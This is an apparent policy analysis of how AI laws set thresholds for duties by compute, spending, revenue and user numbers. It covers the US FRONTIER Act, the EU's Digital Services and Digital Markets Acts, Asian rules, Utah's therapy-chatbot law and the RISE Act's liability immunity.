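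The government could step in only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. A verifier that finds such a risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for renewable periods of up to 90 days after a full one. This power would extend to all three tiers, but only the few companies in the top tier would have a verifier required to report such a risk.

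### Why revenue and spending both count

A provider must meet both the revenue and spending tests to leave the first tier. A lab that has spent $6 billion on AI but earned nothing stays there. It becomes a large developer when its revenue over three years exceeds $50 million, an average of less than $17 million a year. A company with $4 billion in revenue and $30 billion in AI spending would be a large developer but not a very large one. Because the tests include affiliates, a big technology company could not avoid the upper tiers by moving its research into a subsidiary that sells nothing.

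The June draft defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The new bill sets a much lower revenue threshold but adds a spending test. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the spending test is there to spare smaller innovators federal paperwork. Spending is also more relevant than revenue to the bill's purpose, since a company that spends a billion dollars developing AI is probably trying to build something powerful. It is less clear why the sponsors kept a revenue test. They may have wanted to exempt companies with no income to pay for audits, although a lab that can raise $6 billion from investors could pay for them with that money.

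DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the June draft, too, would have required all frontier developers to publish reports and disclose incidents, so a lab without revenue has never been entirely exempt. But a developer in the first tier publishes its report when it makes a model available to outsiders, and only large developers must report on risks from internal use. A first-tier lab that keeps its models for its own research would therefore have almost no duties to the government until an incident happened. Yet the bill treats internal use as a source of catastrophic risk, since it lets the Secretary suspend such use.

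Congress could close the gap by requiring either high revenue or high spending instead of both. That would cover the lab with no product, but also a large, profitable company with a modest AI programme if it had crossed the compute threshold. Dropping the revenue test for only the second tier would be more precise.

### Thresholds that can only rise

Section 3(f) allows the Under Secretary to "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not to lower them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, but only to decide whether an increase is warranted.

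There are sensible reasons to raise the thresholds. Computing gets cheaper, so more companies will pass 10^26 operations, some of them with models that are no longer near the frontier. Inflation also lowers the real value of thresholds set in dollars. Members of Congress may be reluctant to let an official, especially the Under Secretary, extend the law to companies they never meant to cover. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, which the department's other under secretaries need.

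However, progress in training methods is a reason to lower the compute threshold. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After two years, a company could match a model that once took 10^26 operations to train with 10^26 ÷ 3^2, or about 1.1 × 10^25. It would have an equally capable model but no duties under the act. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency and to choose thresholds that cover the developers who present catastrophic risk. But if the evidence pointed to a lower threshold, the Under Secretary could only keep the old one and wait for Congress to act.

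The Under Secretary also could not designate an individual model below the threshold, as the European Commission can. A bill that the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) published in July does not use compute. It defines a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. That definition wouldn't become outdated as training methods improved, but a company could not be sure whether it applied until someone had tested the model, and perhaps not even then. Using compute to decide who must test, and test results to decide who has further duties, would combine the advantages of both approaches, provided an official could raise or lower the threshold.

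### Immunity for the verifier

Section 5(q) makes a licensed verifier immune from any claim over losses that result when a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed comes about. The only exception is "willful misconduct" that causes death or serious physical injury.

The exception for wilful misconduct is narrow. The bill borrows its definition from the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other products in a public health emergency. A plaintiff must show that the verifier acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious danger that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. She must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. She also can't obtain the verifier's documents until the court has had a chance to dismiss the claim. If the verifier followed the act and the Under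 Secretary's guidance, the claim fails as a matter of law.

Suppose a verifier carelessly skips half its tests and misses a flaw, and the model then carries out a cyberattack on a hospital network that kills 60 patients. Their families have no claim against the verifier, because carelessness is not wilful misconduct. If the verifier had instead lied, and the attack had cost businesses $2 billion but injured nobody, the businesses would have no claim either, because the exception does not cover property damage.

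The sponsors probably included the immunity because they doubted that anyone would work as a verifier without it. A verifier might earn a few million dollars from a contract and face claims for thousands of times as much after a disaster. It could not easily insure against such claims, and fear of ruin might lead it to fill its reports with caveats. The bill also orders an annual study of the market for verifiers, including whether enough firms have entered it, which suggests that the sponsors worried about a shortage.

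Immunity nevertheless removes one of the main reasons for a verifier to be strict with a company that pays its fees. The bill relies instead on the threat of revoking the verifier's licence. The Under Secretary must write rules that require revocation if models the verifier approved fail to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company ignored its advice. Losing the licence would end a verifier's business, but the threat depends on the Under Secretary's willingness to carry it out, and victims would have no way to force a revocation. A cap on damages, or immunity for honest mistakes but not for gross negligence, would have left victims some ability to sue.

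The text gives the developer no matching protection from liability. A company could hire a verifier, follow every recommendation and still have to defend itself in court after a catastrophe, where the verifier's report would be evidence. A favourable report would help the company show that it had taken reasonable care. It might also help under the risk-utility test for defective products, because the verifier weighs benefits against risks. A report that recommended a fix the company never made could seriously damage its defence. Plaintiffs would know what to ask for because the public can read a redacted version.

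There is a good argument for treating the developer and the verifier differently. The developer decides what to build and when to release it, and keeps the profits, whereas the verifier can only give advice. If the developer were immune as well, victims of a catastrophe might have nobody to sue. Ramakrishnan's worry that companies would create evidence against themselves also applies less here, because a very large developer could not legally avoid the assessment, though it could still try to influence what the verifier wrote.

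### Overriding state law

The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt, or override, state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of such laws. The word "new" is an odd choice, since a state could argue that duties already in force are not new.

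States could still regulate the companies that use AI systems, protect children, and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers. Ordinary tort claims should survive as general law. A developer might argue that a jury would be imposing an audit requirement if it found the company careless for not hiring an outside auditor. Federal courts have sometimes accepted similar arguments about other products, but the exception for general laws makes this one difficult to win.

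The override has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the act became law, while large developers would have at least a year to publish a framework and arrange an audit. During that time, they might not have to follow either California's framework rule or the federal one. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of statements by the bill's supporters, some asked for changes to the timing of pre-emption and for clearer audit rules.

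The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The new bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date, and ARI criticises it for permanently restricting the states. The sponsors also dropped whistleblower protections, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had listed among the draft's main provisions. Some Republicans oppose pre-emption in any form. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter" in June.

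### A duty of care in the Senate, and Anthropic's draft

Senators were meanwhile discussing a bill that would restore something like the duty California and New York had dropped. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* lists the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune among the negotiators. On 11 September, Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reported that the bill would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give the federal courts a role.

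Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that, under the proposed duty, the Secretary of Commerce could have asked a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Unlike in a negligence case, the company would have had to prove its own care, possibly before any injury, so documented controls would have been essential. It is unclear from the reports whether a company that satisfied the Secretary would have gained any protection in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

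The talks had stalled by the end of September. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) doubted that the senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework for catastrophic risks. On the same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Cantwell for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the states' differing rules.

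Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required outside evaluators to hold a licence, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the threat of losing one is the main check on an immune verifier. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue the order without going to court first, and the company could challenge it only once it was final, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's procedure offers more protection against a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it could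 delay an order by days when a model was already doing damage.

The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the election result could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy announced an outline for another broad AI safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

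None of the federal proposals had become law by early December. In September, the FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan would then be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority, which may make it harder to keep a permanent override of state law in the bill.

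## Duties set by number of users and market position

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sorts services by number of users instead of by compute or spending. It covers services that carry, store or find information supplied by other people. Its heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its drafters had social networks, online shops and Google in mind, but ChatGPT has also been in this group since August 2026.

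### How the Digital Services Act counts users

The threshold is 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population, and the European Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5% or more. Every platform and search engine publishes its average number of monthly users at least twice a year. When a service reaches the threshold, the Commission designates it as a "very large" platform or search engine, and the extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. The designation ends only if the number stays below the threshold for a full year, so a service with close to 45 million users doesn't repeatedly gain and lose it.

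The act calls users "active recipients". Someone who looks at a listing on a shopping platform counts, even without an account. A search engine counts people who submit a query and see the results, but not the owners of the websites it lists. According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), a provider should, where possible, count a person once even if they use both a phone and a laptop, and it may leave out bots it can identify. The provider may not track people just to remove duplicates, so a service that many people use without logging in will probably report too many users.

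The case of the fashion retailer Zalando shows how much a platform's user count depends on the counting method. Zalando sells its own stock alongside other sellers' goods, and only the sale of other sellers' goods makes it a platform under the act. More than 83 million people used the site each month. Zalando estimated from its sales figures that about 30 million of them had used the platform part, but it could not identify who had seen other sellers' listings. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025) explains that the EU's General Court therefore allowed the Commission to count all of the site's users. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal, and complained that the law applied unevenly without a common counting method.

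The court also accepted size as a reasonable sign of risk, because a marketplace with 45 million users can expose a large part of the population to dangerous or illegal products. That reasoning applies even if a large service is run as well as a small one.

### Duties above 45 million users

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* requires a very large service to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from its design or use. It must do this at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include illegal content, harm to elections and fundamental rights, and serious consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. Dangerous fasting advice could therefore count if it reached enough people, although it falls outside California's SB 53.

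The company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps against the risks it finds, such as redesigning a feature or checking users' ages. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

The company must also pay an independent auditor to check its compliance each year. The auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months or audited it for more than ten years in a row, and the fee must not depend on the result. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

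Approved outside researchers may request internal data to study systemic risks, which lets them check some of this work. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products properly, two years after designating it, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). A company can therefore break the law by producing a poor risk assessment. Even a company with a good assessment can be sued, because Article 54 lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the act and no provision makes a favourable audit a defence.

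### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The category previously contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the upper tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The tier's duties already covered some AI features inside other services, and the Commission is investigating Grok under the social network X's designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the added duties.

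The designation rested on OpenAI's count of 159.1 million monthly users. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer average of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September. Both figures cover only people who used ChatGPT's search features, so the total number of users must be higher.

A chatbot does not fit well into either of the act's categories, search engine or platform. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can do that, but it can also answer from what its model learned in training. A platform stores information at a user's request and spreads it to the public, whereas ChatGPT composes its own answer and normally shows it to one person. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web.

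Classifying ChatGPT as a platform might have helped OpenAI in court. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that platform laws generally protect companies from liability for content their users upload. Calling ChatGPT a platform could have implied that its answers were somebody else's content.

Under the search label, many conversations may fall outside the added duties. Stan says a request for the names of candidates in a local election should be covered, but a discussion of whom to vote for may not be. If ChatGPT looked up a fasting plan on the web, the duties would apply fairly clearly. If it wrote the same plan without searching, they might not, although the danger to the user would be identical. The legal scholar Joan Barata raised this problem before the designation, arguing in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT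 Under the DSA* that only some of ChatGPT's features are search in the strict sense.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest a way to narrow the gap. A company must assess risks from its service's "related systems", and they think the chat function could be one. This is plausible, since the same model writes both search and chat answers and users move between them without noticing. The Commission has claimed the power to investigate related systems but has not said that they include ordinary chat. Even if the argument succeeds, it would not cover a popular chatbot that never searches the web. Such a service would probably be neither a search engine nor a platform, however many people used it, unless its users could publish material to one another.

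The designation may also affect OpenAI's duties under the AI Act. Recital 118 of that act suggests that when a model is part of a very large platform or search engine, compliance with the DSA's risk rules should create a presumption that the provider has met the corresponding AI Act duties. The presumption does not cover significant systemic risks that the DSA leaves out. OpenAI might therefore use one assessment of election misinformation for both laws, but it would still need separate work on other risks, such as whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

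ChatGPT's growth supports Google's earlier objection that user numbers keep changing. OpenAI reported 11.2 million search users in October 2024 and an average of 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* (2025). Over the next six months, the average was about 120 million. The added duties will begin about 15 months after that period ended. The Commission, which had hoped to decide by March 2026, caused most of the delay, so a quicker procedure would solve much of the problem.

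### The Digital Markets Act's test of market power

The EU's clearest measure of market impact is in a separate law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It covers "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses can hardly avoid if they want to reach customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

- It had at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
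- That service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- It reached both user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

The first condition measures the company's size, the second its position between businesses and consumers, and the third how durable that position is. A company can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds, after investigating factors such as how hard it would be for customers to switch.

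The DMA deals with unfair and closed markets rather than unsafe products. For instance, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' in search results or use private data from its business customers to compete with them. Suppose hundreds of health apps depend on one company's model. A rule like the DMA's could stop the company from using their data to copy the most successful one, but it would not make the company check whether the model gives bad medical advice. Lawmakers could still use the DMA's gatekeeper test to decide which companies should have safety duties.

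The DMA applies only to ten listed kinds of "core platform service", such as search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants. Generative AI is not on the list, and PPC Land reported in August that the DMA did not cover OpenAI. But the DMA already affects chatbots. According to Search Engine Journal, a July 2026 decision lets the maker of a chatbot that searches the web obtain search data from Google if the chatbot counts as a search engine under the DMA.

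Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT's new status makes a gatekeeper designation for OpenAI more likely. The company would easily pass the market-value test, since investors valued it at $500 billion in 2025. It would also easily reach 10,000 business users, because the DMA, unlike the DSA, counts businesses whose websites a search engine indexes. The main obstacle is the need for three qualifying years. ChatGPT had far fewer than 45 million search users in 2024, so the earliest qualifying period would be 2025 to 2027. The presumption could not apply before 2028, although the Commission could investigate and act sooner.

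### Lower thresholds in China, South Korea and India

China's internet regulator has proposed much lower user thresholds for AI companions. Its draft measures of December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. A provider that reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users would have to carry out a security assessment and send it to the provincial regulator. The monthly threshold is about one in 14,000 people in China, compared with one in ten people in the EU for the EU's threshold.

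The draft would also require providers of any size to do an assessment when they launched such a service or substantially changed its technology, so the user threshold wouldn't exempt small companies. It would require a growing company to reassess its service once it had evidence about real users, including their ages, how long they spent with the companion and how the company responded to those in danger. Reassessment suits companion apps well because emotional dependence may not show up in tests before release.

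South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses different triggers for different duties. Models trained with at least 10^26 operations can incur duties to assess and reduce risks throughout their life, if they also meet conditions about how advanced and how dangerous they are. Revenue and user numbers determine which foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. A company must do so if it passes any one of these thresholds:

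- total revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) in the previous year
- an average of one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of that year.

Popularity is a sensible trigger for this duty, because the more Koreans use a foreign service, the more they and the regulator need someone in the country to answer for it. Popularity is weak evidence of whether the company's model could cause a catastrophe, and Korea does not use it to judge that risk.

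Under India's 2021 IT rules, a social media service with more than five million registered users is a "significant social media intermediary". It must publish monthly compliance reports and appoint a complaints officer, a contact for the police and a chief compliance officer, all resident in India. The chief compliance officer can be personally liable if the company fails in its duties.

These rules are tied to a safe harbour. Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects an intermediary from liability for "third party information" if it carries out due diligence and meets other conditions. Under Rule 7, an intermediary that does not follow the rules loses that protection. In 2021, for example, the government told the Delhi High Court that Twitter had lost its immunity because it had not appointed the required officers. Someone who sues a company over a defamatory post after it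 loses the safe harbour must still prove defamation, but the company can no longer end the case by pointing out that a user wrote the post.

This arrangement gives a company a strong reason to keep records of its due diligence, but it probably has little effect on a chatbot provider. A false statement that a model writes about someone is hard to describe as third-party information. The provider could argue that the user's prompt caused it, but a prompt such as "Who is this person?" contributes almost nothing to the answer. Section 79 also generally excludes a company that selects or modifies the information it transmits. If the safe harbour never covered the provider's own output, the threat of losing it gives the provider no reason to take care over that output.

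Amendments that took effect in February 2026 extend the rules' coverage of AI tools but do not settle this question. An intermediary whose tools create synthetic images, sound or video must try to block unlawful material and label the rest. These duties do not cover text. The five-million threshold may not apply to an ordinary chatbot, because it is for social media intermediaries, which are defined as services that mainly connect users with one another.

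### Dean Ball's 25 million

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the White House on AI, offered Congress a draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). It would require developers with more than 25 million monthly US users, averaged over 12 months, to publish a "model behavior specification" if minors might foreseeably use their products. The specification would set out the rules the model must never break, how it handles sensitive subjects and whose instructions come first when they conflict. An annex would describe protections for minors and the evidence from testing them. Developers of language models designed mainly for children would have the same duty however many users they have.

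Ball's draft uses a different trigger for catastrophic risk. A developer that spent $1 billion on AI research and development over 36 months would have to publish a safety framework, even if it had no users. The FRONTIER Act later used the same amount and period for its second tier but added a revenue test. Ball's division is more logical because the number of users shows how many people a model's everyday behaviour affects, but not how powerful the model is.

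The draft would count each natural person in the US who "initiated at least one authenticated session or API call" in a month. An API is the connection through which another firm's software sends requests to the model. More detailed counting rules would be needed, and the Federal Trade Commission could write them.

### One model, five totals

Suppose a provider offers a chatbot app that 20 million people use each month, 12 million of whom use its web search. It also sells API access to 40,000 people, each running a small firm. Those firms report a combined 52 million users for their own products, but some people use more than one, so the firms have only 38 million different users. Eight million of them also use the provider's app.

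| Who counts as a user | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| People who search the web in the app | 12 million | 12 million |
| Everyone who uses the app | 20 million | 20 million |
| App users and API customers | 20 million + 40,000 | 20.04 million |
| Everyone the model reaches, counted once | 20 million + 38 million − 8 million | 50 million |
| All the reported totals added together | 20 million + 52 million | 72 million |

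If these were EU figures, the DSA would use the first row, and the provider would be far below the threshold of 45 million users. The DSA counts each service separately, so people using the other firms' products would not count towards the provider's total. But the 40,000 API customers would meet the AI Act's presumption about reach, which requires only 10,000 registered business users.

If these were US figures, the result of Ball's test would depend on who "initiated" the API call. When a user types a question into the dieting app, the dieting firm's server sends the call. If the firm initiated it, the provider has about 20 million users and owes no specification. If the user did, the provider has 50 million users, well over the threshold, and owes one.

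The 50 million figure best describes how many people a fault in the model could reach, but nobody in the example can calculate it. The provider sees requests from its 40,000 customers but may not know which people are behind them. Each customer knows its own users but not whether they also use another customer's product. To remove the duplicates, the companies would have to match people's identities across thousands of businesses, which would seriously intrude on their privacy just to decide a provider's tier.

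A threshold based on daily rather than monthly users gives more weight to services that people use habitually. If the app's 20 million monthly users each open it on six days out of thirty, it averages 20 million × 6 ÷ 30, or 4 million, daily users. A companion app with the same monthly total whose users return every day would have 20 million. Giving habitual use more weight makes sense if the concern is dependence, but less sense if one bad answer can cause the injury.

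Counting conversations would avoid the need to identify anyone. Suppose each of the 20 million people has ten conversations a month in the provider's app, and each of the 38 million has ten in the other firms' products, for a total of 580 million. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations would appear about 580 times a month, about 380 of them in products that a count of app users leaves out. The provider could estimate the total from its own server logs, though it would need a rule for software agents, which may send thousands of requests to complete one task. If it had published the model's weights, it would have no logs for the copies that other people run on their own computers.

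## Written policies as a defence: Utah chatbots and the RISE bill

A threshold based on user numbers treats a therapy chatbot the same as a recipe chatbot with as many users. A 2025 Utah law applies only to chatbots that offer something like therapy. The RISE Act, a bill in the US Senate, would apply only when a licensed professional uses an AI product to serve a client. The Utah law protects companies that have put certain things in writing, and the RISE Act would too, although Utah's protection is much narrower than it first appears.

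### What Utah's law forbids

*Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2025), usually called HB 452, took effect on 7 May 2025. It covers generative AI chatbots that hold conversations like those between a client and a therapist, if the company claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that they can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. Because of the reasonable-person test, calling a product a wellness companion is not enough to exempt it. The law does not cover apps that only play scripted meditations or match people with human therapists. It has no minimum number of users, so a two-person start-up has the same duties as OpenAI would.

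The company may not sell users' messages or health information. It may share health information only in a few cases, for example with a contractor that needs it to run the service and follows federal privacy rules. It may advertise a product during a conversation if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship, but it may not use what a person types to choose the product, such as by advertising sleeping pills to someone who writes about insomnia. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks.

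Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can order the company to give up money it made by breaking the law. The chapter gives users no right to sue, according to a table of state laws by the maker of a mental-health app (Moen, 2026, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*).

Several other states are stricter. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. "Ban" is too strong for at least one, since Moen reads Tennessee's law as a rule against advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional. In Illinois, *Public Act 104-0054* (Illinois General Assembly) allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and prohibits them from letting AI make therapeutic decisions, but they may use AI for scheduling and billing.

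### What a company must prove to use Utah's defence

HB 452 also creates an affirmative defence. The company must prove that it:

- created, maintained and carried out a written policy that meets the statute's requirements
- filed the policy with the state
- complied with every requirement of the filed policy at the time of the alleged violation
- keeps records of the chatbot's development, including the underlying models, the training data and its continuing work on accuracy and safety.

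The policy must state what the chatbot is for and what it can and cannot do. It must also describe fifteen procedures, including how the company involves licensed therapists in development, identifies foreseeable harms, lets users report bad conversations, responds in real time when someone is in acute physical danger, and puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit. The company must review the chatbot's safety regularly, but it may use its own staff.

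The hardest requirement is that the company must test the chatbot, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that its output poses "no greater risk" to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist. If human therapy led to serious harm in one session out of 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 test conversations without serious harm to be 95% confident that its chatbot's rate was lower, because the 95% upper limit on the true rate after *n* such conversations is about 3 ÷ *n*. Software can easily simulate that many conversations. It is much harder to judge whether a simulated conversation would have harmed a real person, and nobody has a precise rate of harm for human therapists.

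Filing is optional. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot Policy Filing Form* (2026) requires $400 and a signed declaration that the policy meets the statute. The company may also choose to list the therapists who helped write the policy. The Division rejects incomplete applications, and the form warns that a policy might not earn the defence if it falls short of the statute. A company therefore cannot treat a successful filing as official approval.

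The requirement to comply with the whole policy is strict. If a company promises that a therapist will read 200 conversations every week, and the therapist is on holiday in the week of the alleged violation, the company may lose the defence even if the missed review had nothing to do with the violation. Promising more than the statute demands is therefore risky, as it is for a developer writing a safety framework in California. Some other state laws tie their defences to published standards, which gives a company less freedom to choose lenient requirements for itself.

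### Why the defence does not reach an injured user's lawsuit

The defence applies only to administrative and civil actions under two subsections of Utah's licensing law, on "unlawful" and "unprofessional" conduct. Under those rules, a chatbot company's main risk is being accused of practising therapy without a licence. The *Utah Mental Health Professional Practice Act* (Utah Legislature) requires a licence even to say that one will provide mental health therapy.

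If a chatbot encouraged a user to harm himself, his family could still sue for negligence or a product defect, and the defence would not apply. The filed policy might be evidence in that suit. Utah classifies the filing as a public record, so the family's lawyers could probably read the company's promises before they sued. The defence also would not help a company accused of selling users' messages, because the rule on selling them is in a different chapter.

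HB 452's official summary describes "rebuttable presumptions" for companies that comply, but the operative text creates only the affirmative defence. The section had the same wording when Counsel Stack published it as *Mental health chatbots*. In February 2026 a Utah legislator proposed a broader bill on companion chatbots, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), which would have let officials write safe harbour standards. The bill seems not to have passed, since *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) does not list Utah. No company is known to have used the 2025 defence.

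### The RISE Act's conditional immunity

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or RISE Act, on 12 June 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers could qualify if they hold a licence or similar authorisation and owe their clients a duty of care. The bill defines a developer to include anyone who builds the product or sells it under their own name, so both providers and deployers could claim the immunity.

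The developer must publish two documents before deployment and keep them current. A model card describes the training data, the test methods and results, the intended uses and the safeguards, at least as rigorously as competitors describe theirs. A model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden prompts, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate its answers. The developer may leave out trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and it must justify each omission in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, how it can fail and which uses it suits.

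All these conditions concern disclosure. The bill sets no minimum accuracy and requires no particular test, so a developer that accurately reported mediocre results could keep its immunity. Utah's defence, by contrast, requires a company to write a policy and follow it.

The developer has 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way the product fails. Suppose it learns of a dangerous fault on 1 March and publishes nothing. A client injured on 20 March would have no claim, unless the silence was reckless. A client injured on 10 April could sue, but only if the missing update caused the injury. That would be hard to prove if the doctor never read the model card.

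The immunity covers ordinary carelessness, but not recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The bill's definition of an error includes false output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", which is close to what a plaintiff would try to prove in a negligence case.

The bill has made no visible progress. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors and no action since its introduction, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* places it in the Senate Commerce Committee. Its proposed effective date, 1 December 2025, passed a year ago. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in January. It would then need a new Senate sponsor, because Lummis did not seek re-election (Roll Call, 2025, *Wyoming Sen. Cynthia Lummis will not run for reelection in 2026*).

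### A wrong dose, through a doctor and directly

Lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, is poisonous at doses not far above the effective one, and the kidneys remove it from the body. Suppose a psychiatrist asks an AI tool to recommend a dose, and the tool's provider has published everything the RISE Act requires. The tool relies on a two-year-old kidney test and misses a newer one that shows the patient's kidneys are failing, so it recommends twice the safe dose. The psychiatrist prescribes it, and the patient suffers nerve damage that costs her $400,000.

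Whether the psychiatrist could have caught the error depends largely on what the tool displayed. A careful doctor would have noticed the problem if the tool showed the date of the kidney test beside the dose. If it showed only the dose, she might have had to repeat the whole calculation to find the error.

In another version, the patient already has lithium tablets at home. She gives a mental-health chatbot access to her records, asks how many to take, and gets the same wrong answer.

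| Situation | Ordinary tort law | RISE Act | Utah's HB 452 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor could have caught the error | Patient can sue the doctor and the provider | Provider is immune; patient can sue the doctor | No change from ordinary tort law |
| Doctor could not have caught it | Patient can sue the provider, but must prove carelessness or a defect | Patient probably bears the loss | No change from ordinary tort law |
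| Patient asked the chatbot directly | Patient can sue the provider, on the same proof | No immunity, because no professional used the tool | Patient can still sue; the defence could defeat only the state's licensing case |

The second row shows the harshest result of the RISE Act. A doctor who took reasonable care has not committed malpractice, and the patient cannot sue the company whose product made the mistake. The patient might have a claim against the hospital that chose the tool, but only if the hospital was careless.

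Even when the doctor was careless, the patient may not recover everything. Suppose a jury would have put 70% of the blame for a $400,000 loss on the AI provider and 30% on the doctor. In some states the jury may still assign blame to an immune provider, so the doctor would owe $120,000 and the patient would lose the other $280,000. In others the doctor might owe the full $400,000. The bill does not address this.

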